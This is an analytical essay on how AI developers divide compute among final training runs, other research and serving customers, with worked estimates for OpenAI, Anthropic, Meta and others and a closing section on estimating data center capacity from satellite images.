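performance = Tᵃ × Iᵇ

Raising T by 1% improves performance by about a%. The developer can then cut I by about (a/b)% and end up with the same performance as before. The change costs 1% of T and saves (a/b)% of I, so it is worth making as long as T is smaller than (a/b) × I. If T is larger than that, the opposite change saves money. At the cheapest mix, neither change helps:

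T / I = a / b

If a equals b, the developer should split its compute equally between training and inference. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 for each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. If a is twice b, two-thirds of the compute should go to training. Giving one use ten times as much compute as the other would make sense only if a and b differed by a factor of ten, and Epoch AI sees no evidence of such a large difference.

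The formula is a weak guide to the exact split, because moderate departures from the most efficient mix require little extra compute. With a = b, a developer that puts 75% of its compute into training needs only 15% more in total for the same performance. At 90%, it needs 67% more. A 10-to-1 ratio therefore looks wasteful, but the formula is too imprecise to settle whether the R&D share should be 50% or 70%.

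It also assumes a fixed performance target. A company in a race seems more likely to want the best possible performance from a fixed budget, but it should then choose the same ratio, a/b. The split would shift toward training if the developer values the model for reasons that customers don't pay for, such as its usefulness in the developer's own research.

Uncertain demand is a bigger problem, because I covers inference over the model's whole life and the developer has to choose T before it knows how many people will use the model. If the developer plans for an even split and demand is four times what it expected, 80% of that model's compute will go to inference. The developer can't correct this until its next model.

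Growth has the opposite effect on any single year's figures, because the developer pays for training before customers use the model. Suppose inference triples every year and the developer sizes each year's training to match the next year's inference. Each model's compute is then split evenly between training and inference over its life, but in any calendar year the developer spends three times as much on training as on inference, so training gets 75%. OpenAI's figures are roughly consistent with this. Its $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 was much more than it spent on inference that year, but close to the $6.05 billion it paid Microsoft for cost of revenue in 2025. This is only one comparison, so the match could be a coincidence. But if growth keeps the R&D share high, the share should fall toward half when growth slows.

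The comparison also extends the theory, which covers only the training of the model that customers use. At OpenAI in 2024, most R&D compute went to experiments and discarded models. Experiments could count as part of T because they also improve the final model, but the evidence on a and b covers only techniques for trading training against inference. Epoch AI adds that the known techniques may eventually stop working. A company that has already cut its models' inference compute as far as it can would have no way to restore the balance if demand kept growing.

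### Do customers crowd out training?

In early 2026, demand for AI products outran the supply of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages. A feature from The Information, which quotes an executive of the cloud company Nebius, attributes the new shortage to products built on AI models, whereas training had caused the shortage of 2022. Such customer demand would seem to leave less compute for research.

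In Anthropic's accounts, by contrast, spending on serving customers grew by a factor of 2.3 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on training, research and internal use grew by a factor of about 5. When Anthropic ran short of compute, it mostly restricted customers' use. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* thinks AI companies generally prefer limits on use to higher prices, so that everyone still gets some access.

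Revenue is also a poor measure of how many chips are needed to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 14 over the same period, so it earned about six times as much for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A forecaster who assumed that inference compute grows in line with revenue would have expected serving customers to require Anthropic's whole fleet.

Still, customers did use compute that could have gone to research. Anthropic links the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so it settled most of its supply for early 2026 when it was a much smaller company. Over a span of a few months, a chip serving customers is unavailable for training, unless the developer can rent more compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, Anthropic secured $5 billion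 of compute through expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and this was a main reason for its operating loss that quarter. By renting, it gave up some profit but didn't have to take the extra capacity from research.

Serving customers can take only a limited amount of compute from research. If Anthropic had turned away every customer in the first half of 2026, R&D's share of its compute would have risen from about 66% to 100%, increasing R&D compute by about half. OpenAI could have increased its R&D compute by between 56% and 100% in 2025 in the same way. Both companies' compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate increases of this size take three to six months.

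A developer that lost its customers could easily lose more than that, since their payments buy later chips. The amount those payments cover has grown quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 2% of its revenue, or about $23 million, after paying for marketing, partner fees and the cost of serving customers. Its compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion, so investors paid for nearly all of it. A year later Anthropic kept 66%, or about $10.8 billion, well above the $5.9 billion that this compute cost. It still made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year after staff and other expenses, but revenue covered nearly all of its research.

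OpenAI's revenue didn't cover its research spending in 2025. Revenue grew from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion that year, as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The cost of revenue plus sales and marketing slightly exceeded the 2025 revenue, leaving nothing for $19.18 billion of R&D. Investors presumably provided the money because they expected revenue to keep growing, so customers supported the research only indirectly.

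Over a year or more, the argument that customers pay for training looks stronger than the argument that they take compute away from it, at least for Anthropic in 2026. Its finances could now support much more compute. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its November listing was expected to raise another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But it has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

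Those commitments make Anthropic's future R&D compute depend on sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, and notes that growth slowed in the third quarter. If demand stalled, Anthropic could have more compute for training for a year or two, because several of its largest contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, and it could train on the ones customers no longer needed. Later it would run short of money for new contracts, which could reduce its training compute.

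## How much research compute goes into a single training run?

OpenAI and Anthropic spend at least half of their compute budgets on R&D, but the training runs that produce released models seem to use only a small part of that R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Model releases counted | Share spent on final runs |
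|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

### Where the figures come from

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings. OpenAI's $5 billion rests partly on a guess that it spread its research costs over two years. If it spread them over four, its R&D compute spending was $7 billion and the share that went to final runs was just under 7%. The leaked accounts suggest the share could not be much lower. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's entire R&D expense in 2024, presumably including salaries, was $7.81 billion. Even if all of that had been compute, final runs would have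 accounted for about 6%.

Developers pay for a model's training before they release it, so Denain and Wu compare each period's spending with the releases one quarter later. The lag matters when spending grows quickly. If R&D spending triples every year and the true lag is two quarters, the relevant spending is about 25% lower, and Z.ai's share would be 16% instead of 12%.

The Chinese companies' spending totals may also be too low, which would make their shares too high. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside computing services, but the company also owns some hardware. Epoch AI's other figure for MiniMax, $142 million, covers only nine of the twelve months in the table.

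None of the three companies disclosed what its final runs cost. For most models, Denain and Wu start from an estimate of the training compute and convert it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The first part gives the number of chip-hours. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, on H100s in 16-bit precision at 30% utilization:

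5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600) = about 470 million H100-hours

At $2 an hour, this costs about $0.9 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the actual cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. The actual cost may have been lower because xAI owned its chips and didn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, or because it did some of the training in 8-bit precision, which would have needed about half as many chip-hours.

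Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Over those ranges, the cost of the same run varies from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. To estimate the effect of this uncertainty, they draw random values from the ranges 50,000 times, applying the same utilization and price to every model in each draw. An error in either therefore affects all of a company's models in the same direction and doesn't average out.

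Reinforcement learning makes the conversion harder because producing rollouts uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put chip utilization during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The appendix's range makes each FLOP of reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. This would have little effect on the cost of older models, which used little reinforcement learning, but could change the cost of newer ones substantially.

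### The largest run at each company

Each percentage in the table covers all of a company's final training runs, but a forecast of training scale usually needs only the largest run. At OpenAI, most of the spending on final runs went to GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train this model than about its training FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and the same $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

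The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million H100-hours and $390 million, or 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and if the three errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million, or 4% to 15% of R&D compute spending.

MiniMax's largest run was for Hailuo 02, a video model. The median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, which is 13% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu also describe Hailuo 02 as about 40% of the company's total for final runs, which would make it only 9% of R&D compute spending. Either share is about a tenth, similar to the share for OpenAI's largest run.

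### What the rest pays for

The other 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The experiments include "derisking" runs, in which developers test parts of a design before committing to a large run. Some of the money also goes to chips that sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix failed jobs. There is no public breakdown of spending among these uses.

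Because of that idle time, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If final runs used 10% of the chip-hours at 30% utilization, and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would perform 18% of the FLOP. They would still occupy only 10% of the chips on average over the year, so the share of spending is the right one to apply to a count of H100e.

It also isn't always clear what compute counts as part of a final run. Developers often use a large model to produce data or training targets for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Counting it would raise the final runs' share, even though the developer used its chips the same way.

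Denain and Wu also consider whether companies behind the frontier should have a higher share, since a company that copies methods proven elsewhere can skip many experiments and put more of its compute into the final run. MiniMax fits this explanation. Its share is high, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends heavily on its Hailuo models. Without them, its median share falls to 12.2%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on those models.

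This is weak evidence about followers because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. OpenAI's figure is the most relevant for a company at the frontier, even though it is two years old.

### Average share and peak share

A run that uses 10% of a year's R&D compute occupies far more than 10% of the chips while it is running, because it doesn't last all year. The 10% is its average share. Its peak share is the fraction of R&D capacity that it occupies while it lasts. If R&D capacity stays constant:

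peak share = average share × 365 ÷ length of the run in days

A 100-day training run that uses 10% of a year's research compute would take up about 36% of the developer's research chips while it runs. For more than three months, researchers would have less than two-thirds of their usual chips for everything else. Stretching the run to 200 days would lower the share to about 18%, but the model would come out more than three months later.

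The share of R&D capacity that a run occupies also depends on its timing, because a fast-growing company's capacity changes during the year. If capacity quadruples over the year, a run that uses 10% of the year's total R&D compute would occupy about 65% of capacity if it took place in the first 100 days, but only about 24% in the last 100. A developer that expects a large delivery of chips has a good reason to delay its biggest run.

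We can roughly check this against GPT-4.5, whose main training run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, which suggests perhaps 0.35 gigawatts midway through the run. If the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at 1,453 watts per chip, it needed 58 to 145 megawatts, or 17% to 41% of OpenAI's capacity. If R&D had 74% of the chips, the run occupied 22% to 56% of R&D capacity. A peak share near a third is therefore plausible for a frontier run, but this range is too wide to narrow the estimate much.

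The size of a run is its average share multiplied by a full year of R&D compute, or its peak share multiplied by the R&D compute available during the run. Multiplying the average share by only 100 days of compute understates the run's size by a factor of 3.65. The peak share is a better guide than the average share to how many chips a developer must connect together.

### Two runs that used less than the available hardware

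In October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*. Meta later reported in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that it pre-trained Behemoth, the largest model in the family, on 32,000 GPUs, presumably H100s. That is less than a third of the number in the cluster Zuckerberg described.

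Meta published enough detail to estimate the size of the run. Training takes about six operations for each token and each active parameter, meaning each of the network's internal numbers that the model uses for that token. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each GPU achieved 390 trillion operations a second, about 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak, so the job would have taken around 48 days. At the same speed, 100,000 H100s could have performed 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A forecaster who assumed such a run would have overestimated Behemoth's pre-training compute by a factor of six or seven.

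Meta hasn't explained what the other chips were doing. It also trained two smaller Llama 4 models, but each had only 17 billion active parameters and would have needed about 6% as much compute as Behemoth for the same amount of data. Experiments probably used much of the remaining capacity, and some of the cluster may not have been ready.

Behemoth also shows how a big run can fall entirely outside the final runs' share. Meta never released the model, which the technical notes *Llama 4* attribute to poor performance. But Meta had already used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, one of the smaller models it did release.

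OpenAI's total compute has grown, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times as much as the one before, and Transformer reports that continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. Under the worked example's assumptions, a run of that size would take 390,000 H100s for 100 days. That is slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2024, but less than a quarter of its fleet a year later.

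A lack of chips may therefore have ruled out the largest version of GPT-5, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI used less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation starts with the reasoning techniques introduced around September 2024, which made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training by roughly a factor of 10 and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training is no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that uses the new techniques.

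OpenAI could still have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because tests on a large model are slow and expensive and suitable training tasks were scarce. A delay would also have hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although OpenAI could have achieved the same saving by training a large model first and using it to train a small one.

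### Has reinforcement learning raised the share?

Until 2024, most language models got about 100 times as much pre-training compute as post-training compute, so even a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning hardly changed a run's total compute. But Epoch AI cites one estimate that reinforcement learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and another tenfold increase would then make the whole run 5.5 times as large. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

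Larger final runs raise their share of R&D compute spending only if they grow faster than the rest of it. OpenAI's seem to have fallen behind in 2025, when its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. If GPT-5's final run cost no more than the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it accounted for at most about 4% of the $9 billion. The share for all final runs could be higher, because reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP and OpenAI released other models that year. But reinforcement learning also needs many experiments, so it increased spending on both the final run and the research around it.

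The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Denain and Wu hoped that further stock-market listings would provide better data, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't separate final runs from other research. There also seems to be no public estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

OpenAI researchers' growing use of coding agents would push the share down. Epoch AI finds that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. It is inference for research, so it counts as R&D compute and competes with training for the same chips. It isn't clear how large it is relative to OpenAI's other R&D compute, but it would soon be substantial if it kept growing at that rate.

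Developers may also delay a run for reasons unrelated to cost. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic presumably used its chips for other work in the meantime.

If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, a run in mid-2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost about $4.7 billion under the worked example's assumptions, or half that in 8-bit precision. Tom's Hardware attributes at least $5.9 billion to Anthropic's training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, which is about $12 billion at an annual rate. A run on the trend would have taken 20% to 40% of that annual amount. So either the largest runs now take a much bigger share than GPT-4.5 did, they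 have fallen behind the trend, or each FLOP has become much cheaper. About a tenth remains a reasonable starting point for the share taken by a frontier developer's largest run, but a quarter is quite possible.

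## Can chips be switched between serving and training?

If a developer wants a bigger training run than its research chips allow, it can use chips that were serving customers. Most chips in frontier developers' fleets can do either job. But the two jobs strain different parts of the hardware, so a group of chips that serves users well may be poorly suited to training.

### What each job needs

Pre-training mostly needs arithmetic and a fast network. The software processes a large batch of text at once, so a chip uses each number it loads from memory in many calculations, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. The chips also combine their results over the network after every batch. In a hypothetical 100-day run in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, they do this about 1.8 million times, or once every five seconds.

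Serving customers depends more on memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to reload the model's parameters from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain on the website of the cloud company DigitalOcean. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* estimates that a chip serving only a few users performs one or two operations for each byte it loads, although it has enough arithmetic units for 200 to 300, which leaves about 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

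Serving many users together helps because the chip can load the parameters once for all of them. But each user needs a separate cache, and AI agents need very large ones. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis rebuilt its benchmark for inference hardware around real traffic from coding agents. It had previously tested single requests of about 8,000 tokens, and now includes long conversations and the bursts of requests that occur when one agent starts several others.

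Inference also needs far fewer chips to work together. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has over 14 terabytes of shared memory, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a description of the company's Fairwater data centers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte in 8-bit format, which leaves plenty of room for caches, so the rack can serve users without exchanging data with other racks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses this arrangement to model how many people the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could serve.

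A cluster with a network fast enough for pre-training can also serve customers, though much of its network will sit idle. Racks without such a network would slow down any large pre-training run they joined.

### One reinforcement-learning step

Many of the chips used to train a new model run inference, because reinforcement learning needs so many rollouts. If a developer is teaching a model to program, and each training step uses 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, the model has to generate 16,000 attempts per step.

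1. Servers load the current version of the model and produce 16,000 rollouts. No rollout depends on another, so separate racks can produce them, even in different buildings.
2. Test software runs the resulting programs and scores them, mostly on ordinary processors. If another model does the scoring, that is inference too.
3. Training software uses the scored rollouts to work out how to adjust the model. The chips that do this have to combine their results, as in pre-training, so they need the tight network.
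4. The training chips send the adjusted parameters to the servers, and the next step begins. For a trillion-parameter model in 8-bit format, that means sending 1 terabyte. This takes ten seconds over a single link at 800 gigabits per second, the speed of the connections between chips at Fairwater.

Slow rollouts can still hold up a training step, since a long programming task may take hours. Developers can reduce the wait by letting servers start new rollouts before the latest parameters arrive. But training works less well if the rollouts come from too old a version of the model.

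Inference hardware could plausibly do half or more of the work of reinforcement learning. Frontier developers don't publish how chip time is split between generating rollouts and training on them, but a rough estimate is possible. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so the two parts need equal chip time if training runs at 30% utilization and the servers generating rollouts run at 10%. If the servers run at 5%, rollouts take two-thirds of the total.

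Synthetic data is even easier to produce on such hardware, since a developer can save the text and train on it weeks later. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large future run to go to rollouts and synthetic data instead of pre-training.

A developer can use serving chips to expand pre-training even when those chips aren't suitable for pre-training themselves. It can move rollouts and data generation from its training cluster to the serving chips, then use the freed part of the cluster for pre-training. This works until the cluster has none of that work left to move.

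A developer can also produce rollouts at off-peak hours, because no user is waiting for them. In March 2026 Anthropic temporarily doubled its usage limits at off-peak times to spread demand more evenly, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. This suggests it had spare serving chips at those hours, which it could have used to produce rollouts without taking capacity from its customers.

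### Fairwater and Colossus 1

Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites, including one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta, to be flexible. Each site connects its Blackwell chips in a single network that can hold hundreds of thousands of them. In November 2025 Microsoft described the design as well suited to training frontier models but also "built with fungibility in mind", meaning that the company can reassign the chips to other uses. It explained that training now includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, which have different requirements. Microsoft can also divide such work among sites over dedicated long-distance links.

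This is a supplier's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for how often or how quickly Microsoft reassigns chips. The four uses it lists are all part of developing models. Microsoft makes a broader claim only at the end, where it says Fairwater can serve "the full spectrum of modern AI workloads". That is believable, because serving customers demands less of the network than pre-training does. It also means that a site with all the hardware for a frontier run could spend most of its time on other work.

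Colossus 1, the Memphis site that SpaceX leased to Anthropic, has changed uses in this way. Tom's Hardware calls it Grok's original cluster and says the mix of chip types may be a key reason for the lease, though the article's headline makes the stronger claim that the mixed design "couldn't be used to train Grok". Mixed chips make pre-training less efficient because faster chips have to wait for slower ones unless the software divides the work unevenly. In inference, each group of identical chips can serve its own users at its own speed. If Anthropic used Colossus 1 for pre-training, it might get much less out of the site than the chip count suggests.

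### Chips designed for inference

Some newer chips would be harder to switch. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with Broadcom to run language models. According to Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*, OpenAI plans to install the first ones by the end of 2026 and eventually to deploy gigawatts of them.

Jalapeño is less flexible than a GPU but potentially much cheaper for the work it targets, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI debuts Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, puts the saving at roughly half, though there are no independent benchmarks yet. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, called the chip "a very general purpose device", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, but he probably meant that it can run different language models, not that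 it can train them. OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia's GPUs for training.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it will use Jalapeño for rollouts, but producing a rollout is nearly the same work as answering a user. Counting these chips in full toward pre-training would be a mistake, but so would leaving them out of R&D compute. The same applies to Google's TPU 8i, another inference chip, which has 288 gigabytes of fast memory compared with 192 on Nvidia's B200. Spheron, a cloud company, finds Google's claims for the chip more convincing for reinforcement learning and long reasoning than for other work, but it has no independent measurements.

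Nvidia now has an inference chip too, based on technology licensed from the startup Groq, according to The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom’s ‘Jalapeño’ AI chip*. Anthony reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (2026) that SambaNova, a smaller chip company, sells air-cooled inference racks for existing telecom sites and shared data centers because new AI data centers take too long to build. These sites are unlikely ever to hold a frontier training cluster, because racks like Fairwater's draw about 140 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling, and no high-speed network connects the small, scattered sites.

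Hardware may become more specialized. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that different uses of AI agents need such different ratios of arithmetic to memory that data centers will have to mix several kinds of hardware. If so, developers will be able to switch a smaller share of their chips to pre-training.

These chips probably made up only a small part of OpenAI's fleet in early 2026, when OpenAI said it used Nvidia's chips for the vast majority of its inference. OpenAI wanted alternatives to cover only about 10% of its inference needs eventually, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI „îi întoarce spatele” lui Nvidia?*. Gigawatts of Jalapeño would raise that share well above 10%.

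### What a switch costs

General-purpose chips have also become better at inference, so moving them from serving to training now gives up more inference work. Epoch AI estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, so an average H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

If demand had grown only as fast as compute, a developer that used half of its chips for customers could have served them with 28% a year later and moved the other 22% to R&D. But demand seems to have grown faster. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's service for software developers handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March, a rate of at least sixfold a year. Because each chip can now serve more, moving one H100e into pre-training takes away 1.8 times as much agentic serving capacity as it did a year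 earlier.

Contracts also limit switching. A developer can't reassign the chips that a cloud company uses to host the developer's models, and the developer's own leases may be short. For example, the 90-day notice period for Colossus 1 is shorter than a 100-day training run. Spare capacity doesn't always go to training. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, some developers may have rented more servers than they needed and are now renting them out.

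Customers also expect a reliable service. Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, 2026, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99%, which would allow 13 minutes of outages over the same period. The founder of the software company Retool told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages. If an AI developer takes chips from a service that is already struggling, it can lose customers for much longer than the training run lasts.

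In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video app, partly to move compute to coding and business products. Those chips went from serving one group of customers to serving another, so this is evidence that OpenAI can reassign chips, but not that it would reassign them to training.

### Moving a fifth of the serving chips

The median estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e. If a developer with that capacity used half of it, or 870,000 H100e, to serve customers, moving a fifth of that half to training for 100 days would add about 170,000 H100e, a tenth of the developer's total. At 30% utilization, these chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit precision over the 100 days, nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4's whole training run.

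The developer's R&D compute rises by 20% during the 100 days, but by only about 5% over the year. But a single run that already uses a third of the R&D chips, or 290,000 H100e, grows by 60% if all the extra chips can either join it or take over rollouts from chips that can.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 averaged about $36 million a day. If revenue fell in proportion to serving capacity, the switch would cost about $0.7 billion. The loss could be larger, because revenue was growing through the year and some customers might not come back. It could be smaller if OpenAI started by restricting free users.

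Renting the same amount of compute would cost about as much. In April 2026 a Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour, 48% more than two months earlier. At that price, and at 2.53 H100e per chip, renting 0.17 million H100e for 100 days would cost nearly $0.7 billion. A developer that could find enough chips to rent would presumably do so and keep serving its customers. Switching chips from serving to training makes more sense when there are none to rent, but in such a shortage serving also brings in more revenue per chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts this kind of shortage soon for long agentic tasks.

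### Should a forecast count the serving chips?

The best argument for counting all switchable compute is that companies could afford to switch if the stakes were high enough. At its average revenue for 2025, OpenAI would have lost about $3.6 billion by turning away every customer for 100 days. A company might accept that loss if it expected a much larger training run to produce a transformative system, and a government might order the switch. Most of the chips are general-purpose, and many of the poorly connected ones could generate rollouts and synthetic data. A forecaster who counted only the chips now assigned to training would miss this possibility.

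The best argument for counting only assigned compute is developers' past behavior. When compute was scarce in 2026, OpenAI moved chips between products, and Anthropic rented more at high prices. Anthropic's R&D share rose, but it could have done so because the company assigned new chips to research, without taking any from customers. Developers have been able to switch chips for years, so the historical trend in training compute already reflects how much they did. Adding all the switchable chips to a forecast based on that trend would assume a change in behavior that nobody has observed.

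For a forecast that extends the trend, the second argument seems stronger. Someone worried about a sudden jump should include some of the serving chips, but probably not all of them. Nobody has measured how many a developer could switch to training before its business suffered badly. A fifth seems feasible, since the developer could limit free use and direct people to smaller models. Switching most of them would drive away the paying customers who fund the next generation of chips.

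## What can a site reveal about how it is used?

Outsiders can measure a data center's capacity fairly well from satellite images and public documents, but they can rarely tell what its chips are used for. Company accounts give a rough split between research and serving customers, but only for a developer as a whole, not for any one data center.

### From cooling fans to H100e

Epoch AI's researchers find most sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. On satellite images they look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The cooling units are the most useful for measurement. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of heat a site can remove indicates how much power its chips can draw:

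IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products estimates each cooling unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and width of its fans. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

The next step is to work out how many chips that power could run. A few companies disclose their chips. For the rest, Epoch AI converts power to chips much as it did for OpenAI's fleet, assuming that each site has the chip models its owner was buying about three months earlier. How much compute a site gets from its power depends heavily on the chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a site in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site's Huawei chips provide 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts. That is about 40% as much compute per watt as at Colossus 2.

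OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, illustrates these steps. Epoch AI had six estimates of one building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 50,000 B200 processors (each GB200 contains two), or 127,000 H100e. Epoch AI put the whole site at about 130,000 H100e in September 2025, and its estimates have since risen by multiples of roughly that amount.

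The cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings. But its results have been between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those sites, however. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google data center in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers, and the water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

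Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Fairwater building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Satellite images also help check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August.

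None of these steps depends on the workload. If every chip at Abilene switched from training to answering ChatGPT users, the estimates of power and H100e would stay the same. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center includes sites for experiments, training or serving customers, and the buildings at one site may not share a network. Images can at least show that a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged one building operational partly because spinning fans had left colored smears in the image.

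### Signs of training and inference

The ratings below are judgments about how useful each sign is today, because no published study seems to have tested them against sites with known workloads.

| Sign | What an inference site would look like | Can outsiders observe it? | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named tenant | The tenant or owner says it serves customers there | Sometimes, from announcements and filings | High for the user, moderate for the use |
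| Chip type | Chips designed only for inference | Rarely; trackers usually infer the type | High for inference-only chips, low for others |
| One network across the site | Small groups of racks with slower links between them | Only if the company describes it | Moderate |
| Rack density | Air-cooled racks with lower power, at some sites | Partly, from cooling equipment | Low |
| Missing backup generators | Enough generators for the full load | Yes, from images and air permits | Low |
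| Distance from users | Near large cities | Yes | Very low |
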